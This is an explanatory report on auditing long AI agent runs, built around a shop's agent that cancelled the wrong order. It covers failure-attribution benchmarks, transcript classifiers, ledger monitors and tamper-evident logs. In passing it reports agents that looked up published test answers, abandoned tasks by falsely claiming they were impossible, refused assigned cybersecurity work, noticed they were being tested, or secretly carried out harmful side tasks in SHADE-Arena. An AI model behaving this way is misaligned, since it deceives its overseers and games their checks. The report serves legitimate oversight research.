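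The system did worst on the type of question the shop needs answered. When it named the wrong source for a value, it usually chose a later mention of it. In one run, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order at step 12 and reused it at step 17, and the system named step 17 as the source. In the shop's run, it might stop at the agent's note before reaching the order list, where the mistake becomes visible. The histories in A3Bench are short, with a median of about 23 steps, so the results may not hold for a run of 400.

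Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history and doesn't establish what caused the action inside the model. The method could correctly trace 5347 to the order list even if a planted instruction in another email had made the agent choose that row. To test for that, the auditor would have to remove the suspicious email, rerun step 30 many times and see whether the agent started choosing the lamp.

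## How reliably can the step that went wrong be found?

Failure attribution is the search for the step that made a run fail and, when several agents work together, for the agent that took it. The auditor already knows that the outcome was wrong, unlike someone tracing an ordinary action. Rerunning the agent from every step is impractical, so the auditor first needs a short list of steps that may have caused the failure.

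Most researchers look for the decisive step, the earliest step whose error led to the failure. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it through an imagined repair: keep the run unchanged up to step *t*, replace the agent's action there with a correct one, and let the run continue. If it now succeeds, step *t* was a decisive error. The decisive step is the earliest of these:

*t*\* = min { *t* : correcting the error at step *t* makes the run succeed }

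In the shop's run, correcting either the choice at step 30 or the call at step 400 would have saved the pushchair order. The decisive step is step 30 because it came first.

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step that experts marked. Agent accuracy is the share in which the identified step belongs to the right agent, even if it is the wrong step. Agent accuracy is never lower than step accuracy, but the shop would learn very little from it, because one agent did nearly all of the night's work.

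### Results on Who&When

Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the decisive step and the agent responsible. According to *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 126 of the runs come from automatically assembled teams of agents and have at most 10 steps, while the other 58 come from hand-built systems and are longer. The benchmark's creators reported accuracies of 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the longer ones for identifying the decisive step.

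Newer models do better. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these results for models that they simply prompted to name the step:

| Model | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, longer runs | Agent accuracy, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |
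| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

These percentages come from 63 short runs and 28 longer ones, about half of the benchmark. On the longer runs, Sol found the step 7 times and Opus 5 found it 10 times. The 95% intervals are roughly 13% to 43% for Sol and 21% to 54% for Opus 5, so a difference of three runs doesn't show which model is better. On the short runs, both models found the step in 32 of 63, with an interval of about 39% to 63%. All four models clearly beat picking a step at random, which Jin and colleagues measured at 16.4% and 5.8%.

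The longer runs in Who&When average only about 29 steps. *Fine-MFA* (2026) includes 107 failed runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen, with a median length of 167 steps. The shop's run has 400 steps, and results on Who&When don't show how often a model would find the right step in a run that long.

The benchmark's logs make the decisive step harder to find because they contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log in at least 21% of the 184 runs. They collected 220 failed runs with full inputs and had an AI agent search the records for the decisive step. It found the correct step in about 30% of runs with the full record and 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. When it could also rerun parts of the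 failed run, the figure rose only to 33%. This is another reason for the shop to store the exact input at every model call.

### Following an error back to its source

Later mistakes are often easier to see than the one that led to them. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a Who&When run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its several attempts to recover also went wrong and look worse than the original click. A judge rating each step separately will tend to pick one of those attempts instead of the click.

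FALAT, the method that Rafi and colleagues developed, deals with this by working out which steps depend on which. A language model carries out each stage:

1. It describes how the task should be done, based on the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong result. It doesn't see the steps in between, because a run built on an early error can look perfectly consistent.
2. It divides the transcript into windows, summarises each one and marks suspicious steps.
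3. It labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, introduce a new error, correct an old one or make no use of it. Steps whose errors never reached the final result drop out.
4. It keeps the three most likely steps, asks whether correcting each one would have led to the right result, and chooses the earliest that passes.
5. It compares this step with the two steps on either side and may change its choice.

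In the shop's run, the labels should show that the note from step 30 introduces the error and that the summary and the final call build on earlier steps.

FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0% on the short Who&When runs and 29.1% on the longer ones. CHIEF, an earlier method that also reconstructs dependencies, reached at most 37.3% and 17.0% with the same models. When Rafi and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, FALAT's accuracy on the longer runs rose to between 43% and 53%, depending on the model. This is a lenient test, because the 11 steps it accepts cover more than a third of an average run. In a 400-step run, though, an answer that close would save an auditor a great deal of reading.

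FALAT doesn't rerun the agent, so it can only use a model to predict whether a correction would have worked. It also processes the windows separately, and Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss links between distant steps. In the shop's run, the misreading and the cancellation are 370 steps apart.

### Auditing a run from several angles

Liang and colleagues built SearchAuditor for the failed search runs they had collected, which average 73 messages. It uses the same model to audit each run in three ways. In one, the model reads the run without a set procedure. In another, it splits the user's question into separate requirements, looks for any that the evidence doesn't support, and goes back to where the agent committed itself without checking. In the third, it plans how to answer the question, then reads forward to the first step that set the run on the wrong path.

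The model then compares the three reports with the original messages around each suspected step. It decides by the evidence rather than by majority vote, so it can accept one report over the other two. For the shop, the audit that works backwards seems the most promising. It would take the requirement "the first one she placed", find no evidence that order 5347 meets it, and trace the choice to step 30.

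With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor identified the exact step in 44.9% of runs, compared with 39.0% for the best simpler method. In 58.7% of runs, it chose a step within the range the annotator considered acceptable. Using three different procedures seems to help a little. On a sample of 300 runs, accuracy was 49.0% with all three, 46.0% with three copies of the general audit, and 44.3% when a majority vote replaced the final comparison.

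Only one annotator labelled each run, after a language model had suggested where the error might be. The results therefore don't show how often a second expert would have chosen the same step.

Another experiment avoided this problem by not using the labels. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi K2.6, restarted each one at the step SearchAuditor had flagged, and added its advice on what to do differently. The agent then answered correctly in 17.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% when it started again from the beginning and 5.6% when it restarted from the same step with only a general reminder to think carefully. The improvement came from the specific advice, so an audit can help an engineer even without proof that it found the cause.

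### Reading the answer from the judge's activations

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations contain information about the step that went wrong, even when the model's answer is incorrect. They ran Who&When transcripts through seven small open-weight models and saved the activations at the end of each step. They then trained linear probes to distinguish the steps that experts had marked from the rest. For a new transcript, the probe scores each step and selects the one with the highest score.

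With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the best prompt identified the step that went wrong in 14.3% of short runs and 7.1% of longer ones. The probe identified it in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of longer ones. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

They tried to close this gap with a method they call grafting, which uses attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on at each point. They first identified one group of heads that tended to focus on the faulty step and another that strongly influenced the written answer. For each new transcript, the software picks a step based on where the first group focuses, then adjusts the second group's output to favour that step. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 30.2% on short runs and 10.7% on longer ones.

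The experiment supports less than the gap's name implies. The probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model wasn't, so some of the improvement may come from the labels. The difference on longer runs also rests on only 8 correct answers against 2. The method could still suit an operator that wants a cheap first check, because the judge doesn't have to be the model that acted. The shop could use a small open-weight model to read its closed agent's transcripts.

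Other researchers have built more elaborate detectors from activations. Jin and colleagues trained theirs on 2,540 runs from outside the benchmark. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues built theirs from failed runs without marked steps and used marked steps only to choose its settings. Their detector gives each step an error score, then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it draws on. Passing scores back would probably help less in the shop's run, where nothing after step 30 looks wrong.

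| Method | Model | Short runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | MiniMax 2.5 for short runs, DeepSeek V3.2 for longer ones | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Probe (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Trained detector (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen 3.5, 27 billion weights | 45.4% | 33.3% |
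| Scores passed back (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The researchers used different parts of the benchmark, so the rows don't establish a ranking. Still, the results are strikingly close for such different methods, using models of very different sizes. One possible reason is that some failures have more than one defensible answer, so the experts' labels limit how well any method can score.

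### Whether a failure has one decisive step

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts, working separately, to mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect the agent to search the web first, while another might accept it starting with code.

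Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model on how closely its own ranking matches, with 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, scoring 0.44 on the longer runs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random answers. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. This is plausible, but ranking scores can't be compared directly with step accuracy, so we can't tell from them how many of the "wrong" answers on Who&When were reasonable.

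Experts agree more when their instructions are stricter. Chen and colleagues asked experts to pick a single step and gave them the full inputs. Before any discussion, the experts' agreement on the step was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement in MP-Bench must therefore come from its more open question, though a score of 0.64 means the experts still disagreed on many runs.

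Software can apply one definition of the step that went wrong without asking experts. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, searched 596 failed runs of simulated airline and shop customer service for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

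For those runs, Naagarajan and Streif followed a convention of labelling the point where the agent gave up. That point is nearly always at the end, so a rule that picks the last step regardless of what the run contains scored between 67% and 96% on their data. The same rule did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed point of no return. A high step accuracy therefore means little without a comparison to a rule this simple.

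### Planting a known error

If experts disagree about causes, researchers can create failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro* (2026) does this for 12,326 failed runs. Its software replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, introduces an error there and lets the agent continue. If the run then fails, the planted error is labelled as the cause. This is much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion, although a later step could occasionally go wrong by chance and cause the failure instead.

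Models find the errors in Who&When Pro more easily than those in Who&When. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a model related to Sol, check runs one step at a time. It found the faulty step in 63.6% of Who&When Pro's text runs, compared with 32.0% of Who&When's short runs and 19.0% of its longer ones. Guessing is also right more often on Who&When Pro, at 25.7%, but this explains only part of the difference.

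Planted errors can also leave traces unrelated to the mistake itself. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that processes each step without the rest of the run. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, it found 95% and 100% of the errors from the agent's reasoning text alone. In one of these systems, the reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs.

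Models trained on these labels learned to rely on that pattern. They scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which hadn't been trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted errors and mistakes that agents made by themselves. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of them, but not the same ones:

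| Type of error | Word-based classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| The agent's own | 20.0% | 54.5% |

The planted and real errors came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. An operator who chose an auditing tool by its score on planted errors could still get one that misses most real errors.

### Which step caused the cancelled order?

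Each definition of the decisive step can lead to a different answer about the shop's run.

| What the auditor looks for | Answer for the shop's run |
|---|---|
| The earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, as in Who&When | Step 30, the misreading |
| The point where failure became inevitable, allowing for checks that should have caught the error (Chen and colleagues) | Step 400 if the agent had been told to compare order dates before cancelling, otherwise step 30 |
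| The first change that put the right result out of reach (Naagarajan and Streif) | Step 400, the cancellation |
| Every step that an expert considers a cause (In and colleagues) | Probably steps 30, 140, 260 and 400 |

MP-Bench comes closest to what the shop needs. Step 30 is the best single answer, but the shop could also have prevented the cancellation by keeping the order list in the summary at step 140, giving the second agent the customer's email at step 260, or doing a final check of the order date at step 400. The shop may want to fix several of these four steps. The list still leaves out the order system's unlabelled sorting, which a method that can only name the agent's steps would miss.

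The experts' marks are still only opinions, so an auditor should treat each marked step as a suspect and test it by resampling.

Who&When Pro's method is more useful for testing the auditing tool itself. The shop could take nights on which its agent handled every email correctly, plant a misread order list in copies of those runs and count how often the tool finds it. These runs would match the shop's real work in length and type of task, which no public benchmark does. The shop should plant several kinds of error at different points, and check that neither a search for unusual wording nor a rule that always names the last step does as well as the tool.

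## How can anyone read millions of tokens?

After tracing one wrong cancellation to step 30, the shop will want to know how many other customers lost the wrong order in the same way. A year of nightly runs comes to 365 million tokens, which would take one person about nine years of full-time work to read. Software can reduce the reading by collecting only the steps that concern each cancelled order. If this produces 1,000 transcripts of about 10,000 tokens each, reading them all would still take 500 hours.

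The shop has several other options, and each tends to miss something different:

| Method | What the shop would do | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| People read a sample | Read 50 transcripts chosen at random | Rare errors |
| Fixed-rule search | List every case in which a customer had several open orders and the agent cancelled the newest | Errors that nobody wrote a rule for |
| AI classifier | Have a model judge whether the agent cancelled the order the customer meant | Errors that show only when one compares distant steps, or that fit none of its categories |
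| Layered summaries | Have a model summarise each part of a run, then summarise the summaries | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Ledgers | Have a model write one factual account of each run and check later questions against it | The contents of messages and long tool results |

### Reading a sample

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common an error is, but the sample must be large to catch a rare one. If the agent cancelled the wrong order in 1% of cases, a sample of 50 transcripts would include none of these errors about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the shop would have to read about 260 of the 1,000 transcripts, which would take 130 hours.

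Reviewers can improve their chances by choosing some transcripts deliberately. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends including transcripts of different lengths, runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It also suggests reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. That saves time, but a reviewer who read only the turns around step 400 of the shop's run would miss what happened at step 30. A deliberately chosen sample also can't show how common an error is unless the reviewers correct for how they chose it.

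### Searching with fixed rules

Keyword searches can miss relevant passages. Dubois and colleagues were investigating why agents had done unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks, and some transcripts showed the agent refusing to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more refusals but missed others that were clear but worded differently.

Rules about behaviour can fail in less obvious ways. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. One of their rules counted a result as checked only if the agent repeated the calculation. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 without comment. The rule recorded no check, although the agent had avoided the error. An agent stuck in a loop can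 also appear to be checking its work because it repeats its calls. The rule's agreement with human reviewers was only 0.29, where 0 is chance.

The shop's rule in the table uses only order records, so it would find every cancellation that fits the pattern of the pushchair order, including those by customers who did want to cancel their newest order. Someone would still have to read the emails to tell which cancellations were mistakes.

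### Running an AI classifier over every transcript

An AI classifier is a model that answers the same question about each transcript. Dubois and colleagues replaced their keyword search with a classifier that sorted runs into four categories: a real attempt, a partial refusal, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and a persistent refusal. It matched a researcher's labels on 99.0% of 400 examples. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents had given up by claiming the task was impossible, so they widened the definition of avoidance to include such claims.

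They built the classifier in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs. The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel and has ready-made classifiers for refusals and for signs that an agent has detected that it is being tested. The tool also accepts records from products such as LangSmith and Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation.

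The AI Security Institute's earlier study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025), examined 6,390 runs of cybersecurity tasks. It reports that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Two others called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call every turn. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken these failures for a lack of skill.

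Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, does similar work. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used it to examine agents on standard tests, including 1,634 transcripts from three of those tests. In eight runs, agents had found the published answers online instead of solving the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers also discovered that one agent's instructions contained real test questions, and discarded its results. Docent now includes an agent, described in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, that investigates a whole collection of transcripts and writes a report citing the runs behind each claim.

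These citations matter because classifiers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Software can check the quotations. In *EAIR* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol inspected 100 transcripts and reported a problem in 29 of them, and software matched all 95 pieces of evidence to passages in the originals. This check rules out invented quotations but not wrong interpretations, and it doesn't show whether the model missed problems in the other 71 transcripts.

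In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured what an automated check missed in their company's food-ordering agent. Human reviewers read every conversation in one batch and found nine recurring problems. The check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged nothing.

These numbers understate how well the AI classifier behind the check performed. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But it could score conversations only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 notes under "brand voice". The pass/fail check did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. The company could fix both faults without a better model.

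Some errors were still harder to catch than others. A reviewer can spot a reply in the wrong language from that reply alone. But when a customer wrote "just confirm my order" after two questions about coffee, a reviewer had to look back three turns to see which order the customer meant. The shop's misreading is the kind of error that reviewers catch by reading earlier turns.

### Summarising in layers

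A model can summarise each part of a single very long run and then summarise the summaries. If the shop divided its million-token run into 50 parts and summarised each in 500 tokens, an auditor could read those 50 summaries in about 75 minutes and open the original text wherever something looked wrong.

As with compaction, the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. If its summary contained only "identified the customer's first order as 5347", the auditor would have no reason to open the original.

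An auditor with a large collection can also start with counts and then move to individual transcripts. *Insights Generator* (2026) instructs an AI investigator to calculate statistics over all the transcripts, compare selected features in 50 to 100 of them, and then repeat a close comparison on two or three different samples. Each piece of evidence must include a quotation. The counts can reveal a pattern that no single summary would mention, but only if the pattern affects something the software can count.

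### Writing a ledger once and checking it many times

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that AI readers' judgements can worsen as transcripts grow. They proposed having one model extract the facts into a short ledger and another judge them. Their ledgers were written for particular kinds of attack. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested whether one general ledger could be used to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the model wrote it.

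The writer, a 12-billion-weight open model called Gemma 4, reads a transcript once and records the agent's actions in a ledger without judging them. It is not shown the rules, or policies, that an auditor will later check. A reader, which is the same model, then receives the ledger and one policy, but not the transcript. It decides whether the agent broke the policy and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The most successful ledgers were plain chronological accounts of about 1,100 tokens.

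The researchers used 900 existing trajectories, 300 from each of three collections. In one collection, SHADE-Arena, half the agents had secretly completed a harmful side task. Some policies banned a single action, such as deleting a file. Others depended on several facts, such as whether the agent had emailed anyone the user hadn't mentioned. Scripts worked out the correct answers from the tool results.

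The main measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a random trajectory that broke a policy got a higher suspicion score from the reader than a random one that didn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the reader always ranks the two correctly.

These are the results for the SHADE-Arena policies that combine facts:

| Policy | 12-billion model, ledger | Same model, full transcript | 31-billion model, full transcript |
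|---|---|---|---|
| No email to anyone the user didn't mention | .840 | .591 | .630 |
| No email outside the organisation to an address the user didn't mention | .668 | .668 | .588 |
| No unmentioned address in a spreadsheet | .637 | .642 | .649 |
| No more than $100 in total payments | .965 | .924 | .986 |
| Average | .777 | .706 | .713 |

The smaller model with a ledger beat the larger model with the full text on average, but most of its advantage came from the first policy. On four of the eight sets of policies, the smaller model did significantly better with the ledger than when it reread the transcript, and there was no clear difference on the other four. The larger model did better than the smaller model with a ledger on some sets, including the SHADE-Arena policies about single actions, where it scored .923 against the smaller model's .882.

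AUC doesn't show how many violations an auditor would catch, because that depends on the score threshold for raising an alarm. At a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless trajectories, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of the combined policies. The larger model caught 45%, and the smaller model with the full transcript caught only 6%.

Ledgers also save tokens when an auditor has several policies to check. Writing one for a SHADE-Arena transcript takes about 31,900 tokens and each check about 2,100, while each rereading takes about 30,100. For *k* policies, the totals are:

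ledger: 31,900 + 2,100*k*

rereading: 30,100*k*

One check takes slightly more tokens with a ledger than with rereading, but two take fewer. For eight checks, Nagarajan and colleagues measured 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with ledgers and 240,000 with rereading. This saving assumes that the policies arrive one at a time. When the researchers put ten policies into a single request in another test, rereading took about 51,000 tokens and a ledger about 48,000, with similar accuracy.

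### Where ledgers fail

Later checks can't use any fact that the ledger leaves out. In 159 runs of agents that operate a computer, the model reading the ledger had an AUC of only .770, compared with .896 when it read the full transcript. Most of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which are too long for a short ledger. Ledgers also did worse on two policies that depended on the content of messages, such as a ban on sharing private information. In the third collection, where users could also operate tools, the ledgers often left out who had taken an action, which led to false alarms.

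For policies about a single action, a script that lists each tool call and its identifiers can be better than a ledger. On one collection, the script scored .963 and the ledger .938, though the script had access to some details that were missing from the text given to the ledger's writer. On policies that combined facts, the script did no better than guessing, partly because it left out the user's messages.

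The shop's case involves two of these weak points, because the order list is a tool result and what the customer wanted depends on the wording of their email. If the writer recorded only "cancelled 5347, the customer's first order", it would copy the agent's mistake into the ledger. The shop should tell the writer to quote each cancellation request and list all of the customer's open orders with their dates. The shop should also keep the transcripts, as Nagarajan and colleagues recommend.

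The study also doesn't show whether the writer would still be accurate on a run as long as the shop's. The median SHADE-Arena transcript has 27,800 tokens, and the researchers left out any above 65,536. The shop's full run is 36 times as long as the median. If the run were shortened to the same degree, its ledger would have about 40,000 tokens, which a person could read in two hours. The researchers didn't test agents that try to mislead the writer either.

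### Estimating the true number of errors

Suppose an AI classifier flags 70 of the shop's 1,000 transcripts, or 7%. Some flags will be wrong, and the classifier will have missed some errors. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of error-free transcripts it flags by mistake. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the flagged share is made up of both:

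flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, this is

(0.07 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6%

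About 76 transcripts therefore contain the error. The classifier caught 61 of them, missed 15 and wrongly flagged 9 others. The corrected estimate is close to the original 7% because the misses and false flags nearly cancel out. The same happened in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for agents, where the correction changed the rate only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

The correction can be much larger if the sensitivity is lower. With the same 70 flags and the same false-positive rate, the estimates would be:

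| Sensitivity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 10.2% |
| 40% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 31.6% |

Sensitivity is hard to measure because someone has to find the errors the classifier missed. Kapoor and colleagues had people check a sample of the transcripts Docent flagged. This shows how many flags were right, but not how many errors Docent missed.

The shop would also have to read some of the 930 unflagged transcripts. Suppose its reviewers confirm 61 of the 70 flags, then spend 50 hours reading 100 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no errors. At 95% confidence, the 930 could contain up to about 26 errors, so the sensitivity could be as low as 70%. If they contained 15, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 18% of the time.

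A second model can help the reviewers decide what else to read. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing different models and having people review the cases where the models disagree. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of the first model's sensitivity. If the reviewers confirm 50 errors that the second model flagged, and the first model had flagged 40 of them, its sensitivity is about 80%. This is probably too high because both models may miss the same difficult cases. Planted errors avoid this problem if they resemble real ones.

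Correction can't produce a reliable estimate if the classifier barely distinguishes good transcripts from bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative if the flagged share is lower than the false-positive rate. If a check flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations, the formula can't recover the true rate.

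The formula also assumes that the classifier is equally accurate across the collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own use of the method. If the shop's classifier misses more errors in long transcripts, a sensitivity measured on short ones will make the estimate too low. The reviewers should check short and long transcripts separately and correct each group's count with its own error rates.

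## How can a log be shown to be unaltered and complete?

All the methods so far rely on the log being genuine. But the shop stores its own log, and after the complaint someone there could have edited the customer's email so that it named the pushchair. The auditor would then find no mistake at step 30. Cryptography can reveal such an edit, as long as the shop can't also change the evidence used to check for it.

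### Chaining the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, called a hash. The Flight Recorder and Sharif's draft both use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same hash. Both formats also fix exactly how software must write each entry, because writing the same fields in a different order would change the hash and look like tampering.

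In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here are four entries from the shop's run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email: please cancel the first one I placed | None | 9c41 |
| 2 | Order list: 5347, then 5182 | 9c41 | 2be7 |
| 3 | Agent's note: cancel 5347 | 2be7 | f058 |
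| 4 | Order 5347 cancelled | f058 | 61ad |

If someone changes the email in entry 1 to "please cancel the pushchair", the hash of entry 1 becomes d3b2. Entry 2 still contains 9c41, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. To hide it, the editor would have to put d3b2 into entry 2. That changes the hash of entry 2, so entry 3 needs a new value too, and then entry 4.

Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate the hashes, and the rewritten chain will pass the check. The change can then be detected only if someone else recorded entry 4's original hash, 61ad. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same weakness in an open-source logging package, where an operator could delete an embarrassing day's entries and recalculate the remaining hashes. The remedy is for an outside witness to regularly store the number of entries and the latest hash. Sharif's draft ends each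 session with an entry count and a hash of the whole session, and recommends storing that hash in a separate system.

A recorder can digitally sign each log entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't forge entries, but the log's owner has the key and can sign a rewritten log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed offered any tamper evidence. The owner may be able to rewrite even a signed log, so an auditor should also ask who holds the key.

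### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

An auditor needs every entry to check a hash chain. A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one entry using only a few hashes. Take eight events with hashes h1 to h8, and let H(a, b) be the hash of a and b joined together:

h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78

h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

Changing any event changes the root. Suppose event 6 is the cancellation. The shop gives the auditor that event and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor hashes the event to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234 to get the root. If this matches a root that the shop published earlier, event 6 was in the log at that time and hasn't changed since. Each extra hash the shop provides doubles the number of events the tree can hold, so for a tree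 of 1,024 events the auditor needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown. If the auditor kept h1234 from when the log had four events, they need only h5678 to confirm that the new root covers the same first four. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which defines public logs of the certificates that identify websites, calls this a consistency proof.

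*Agent Flight Recorder* builds one tree for each batch of events and links the batches together. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the value it publishes is

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches anything before it.

### Where to publish the root

Once someone outside the shop has a dated copy of the root, the shop can't change the entries behind it without being found out. Engineers call this anchoring. The options differ mainly in whom they ask the reader to trust:

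| Where the root goes | How it helps | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Blocks changes and deletions | The shop, or the company that runs the storage |
| Timestamping service | Signs the root together with the time | The service |
| Transparency log | Adds the root to a public Merkle tree | The log's operator, although outside witnesses can check that it only adds entries |
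| Public blockchain | Keeps the root on many independent computers | No single company, but the blockchain has to stay available and its history must not change |

The Flight Recorder's developers consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They suggest that a timestamping service or transparency log may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain if both sides agree on one in advance. They reserve the blockchain for disputes where the sides have no such agreement. The shop and its customer hardly need a blockchain, since an established timestamping service has no stake in the cancelled pushchair order. Two companies whose agents work together without such an agreement have a better reason to use a blockchain.

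Even with a blockchain, the reader has to know which account publishes the shop's roots. Otherwise the shop could anchor two versions of its log from two accounts and later produce whichever one suits it. The blockchain also holds only the root, so if the shop loses the entries, the root proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

### How the Flight Recorder performed

The developers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. They also created forks, in which two versions of a log share the same beginning and then differ, so that an operator could show each version to a different person. These are the shares of changes that each level of protection revealed:

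| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms, but the hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained its hash. Both branches of a fork are valid chains, so only a comparison with the anchored roots shows which came first.

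These results apply to an attacker who changed an event without recalculating the hashes after it. Someone in full control of the machine could rebuild both the chain and the trees, and only the roots stored elsewhere would expose the change. Those roots don't protect a batch until the shop anchors it, so at one event per second and 100 events per batch, an attacker could still rewrite events from up to the last 100 seconds.

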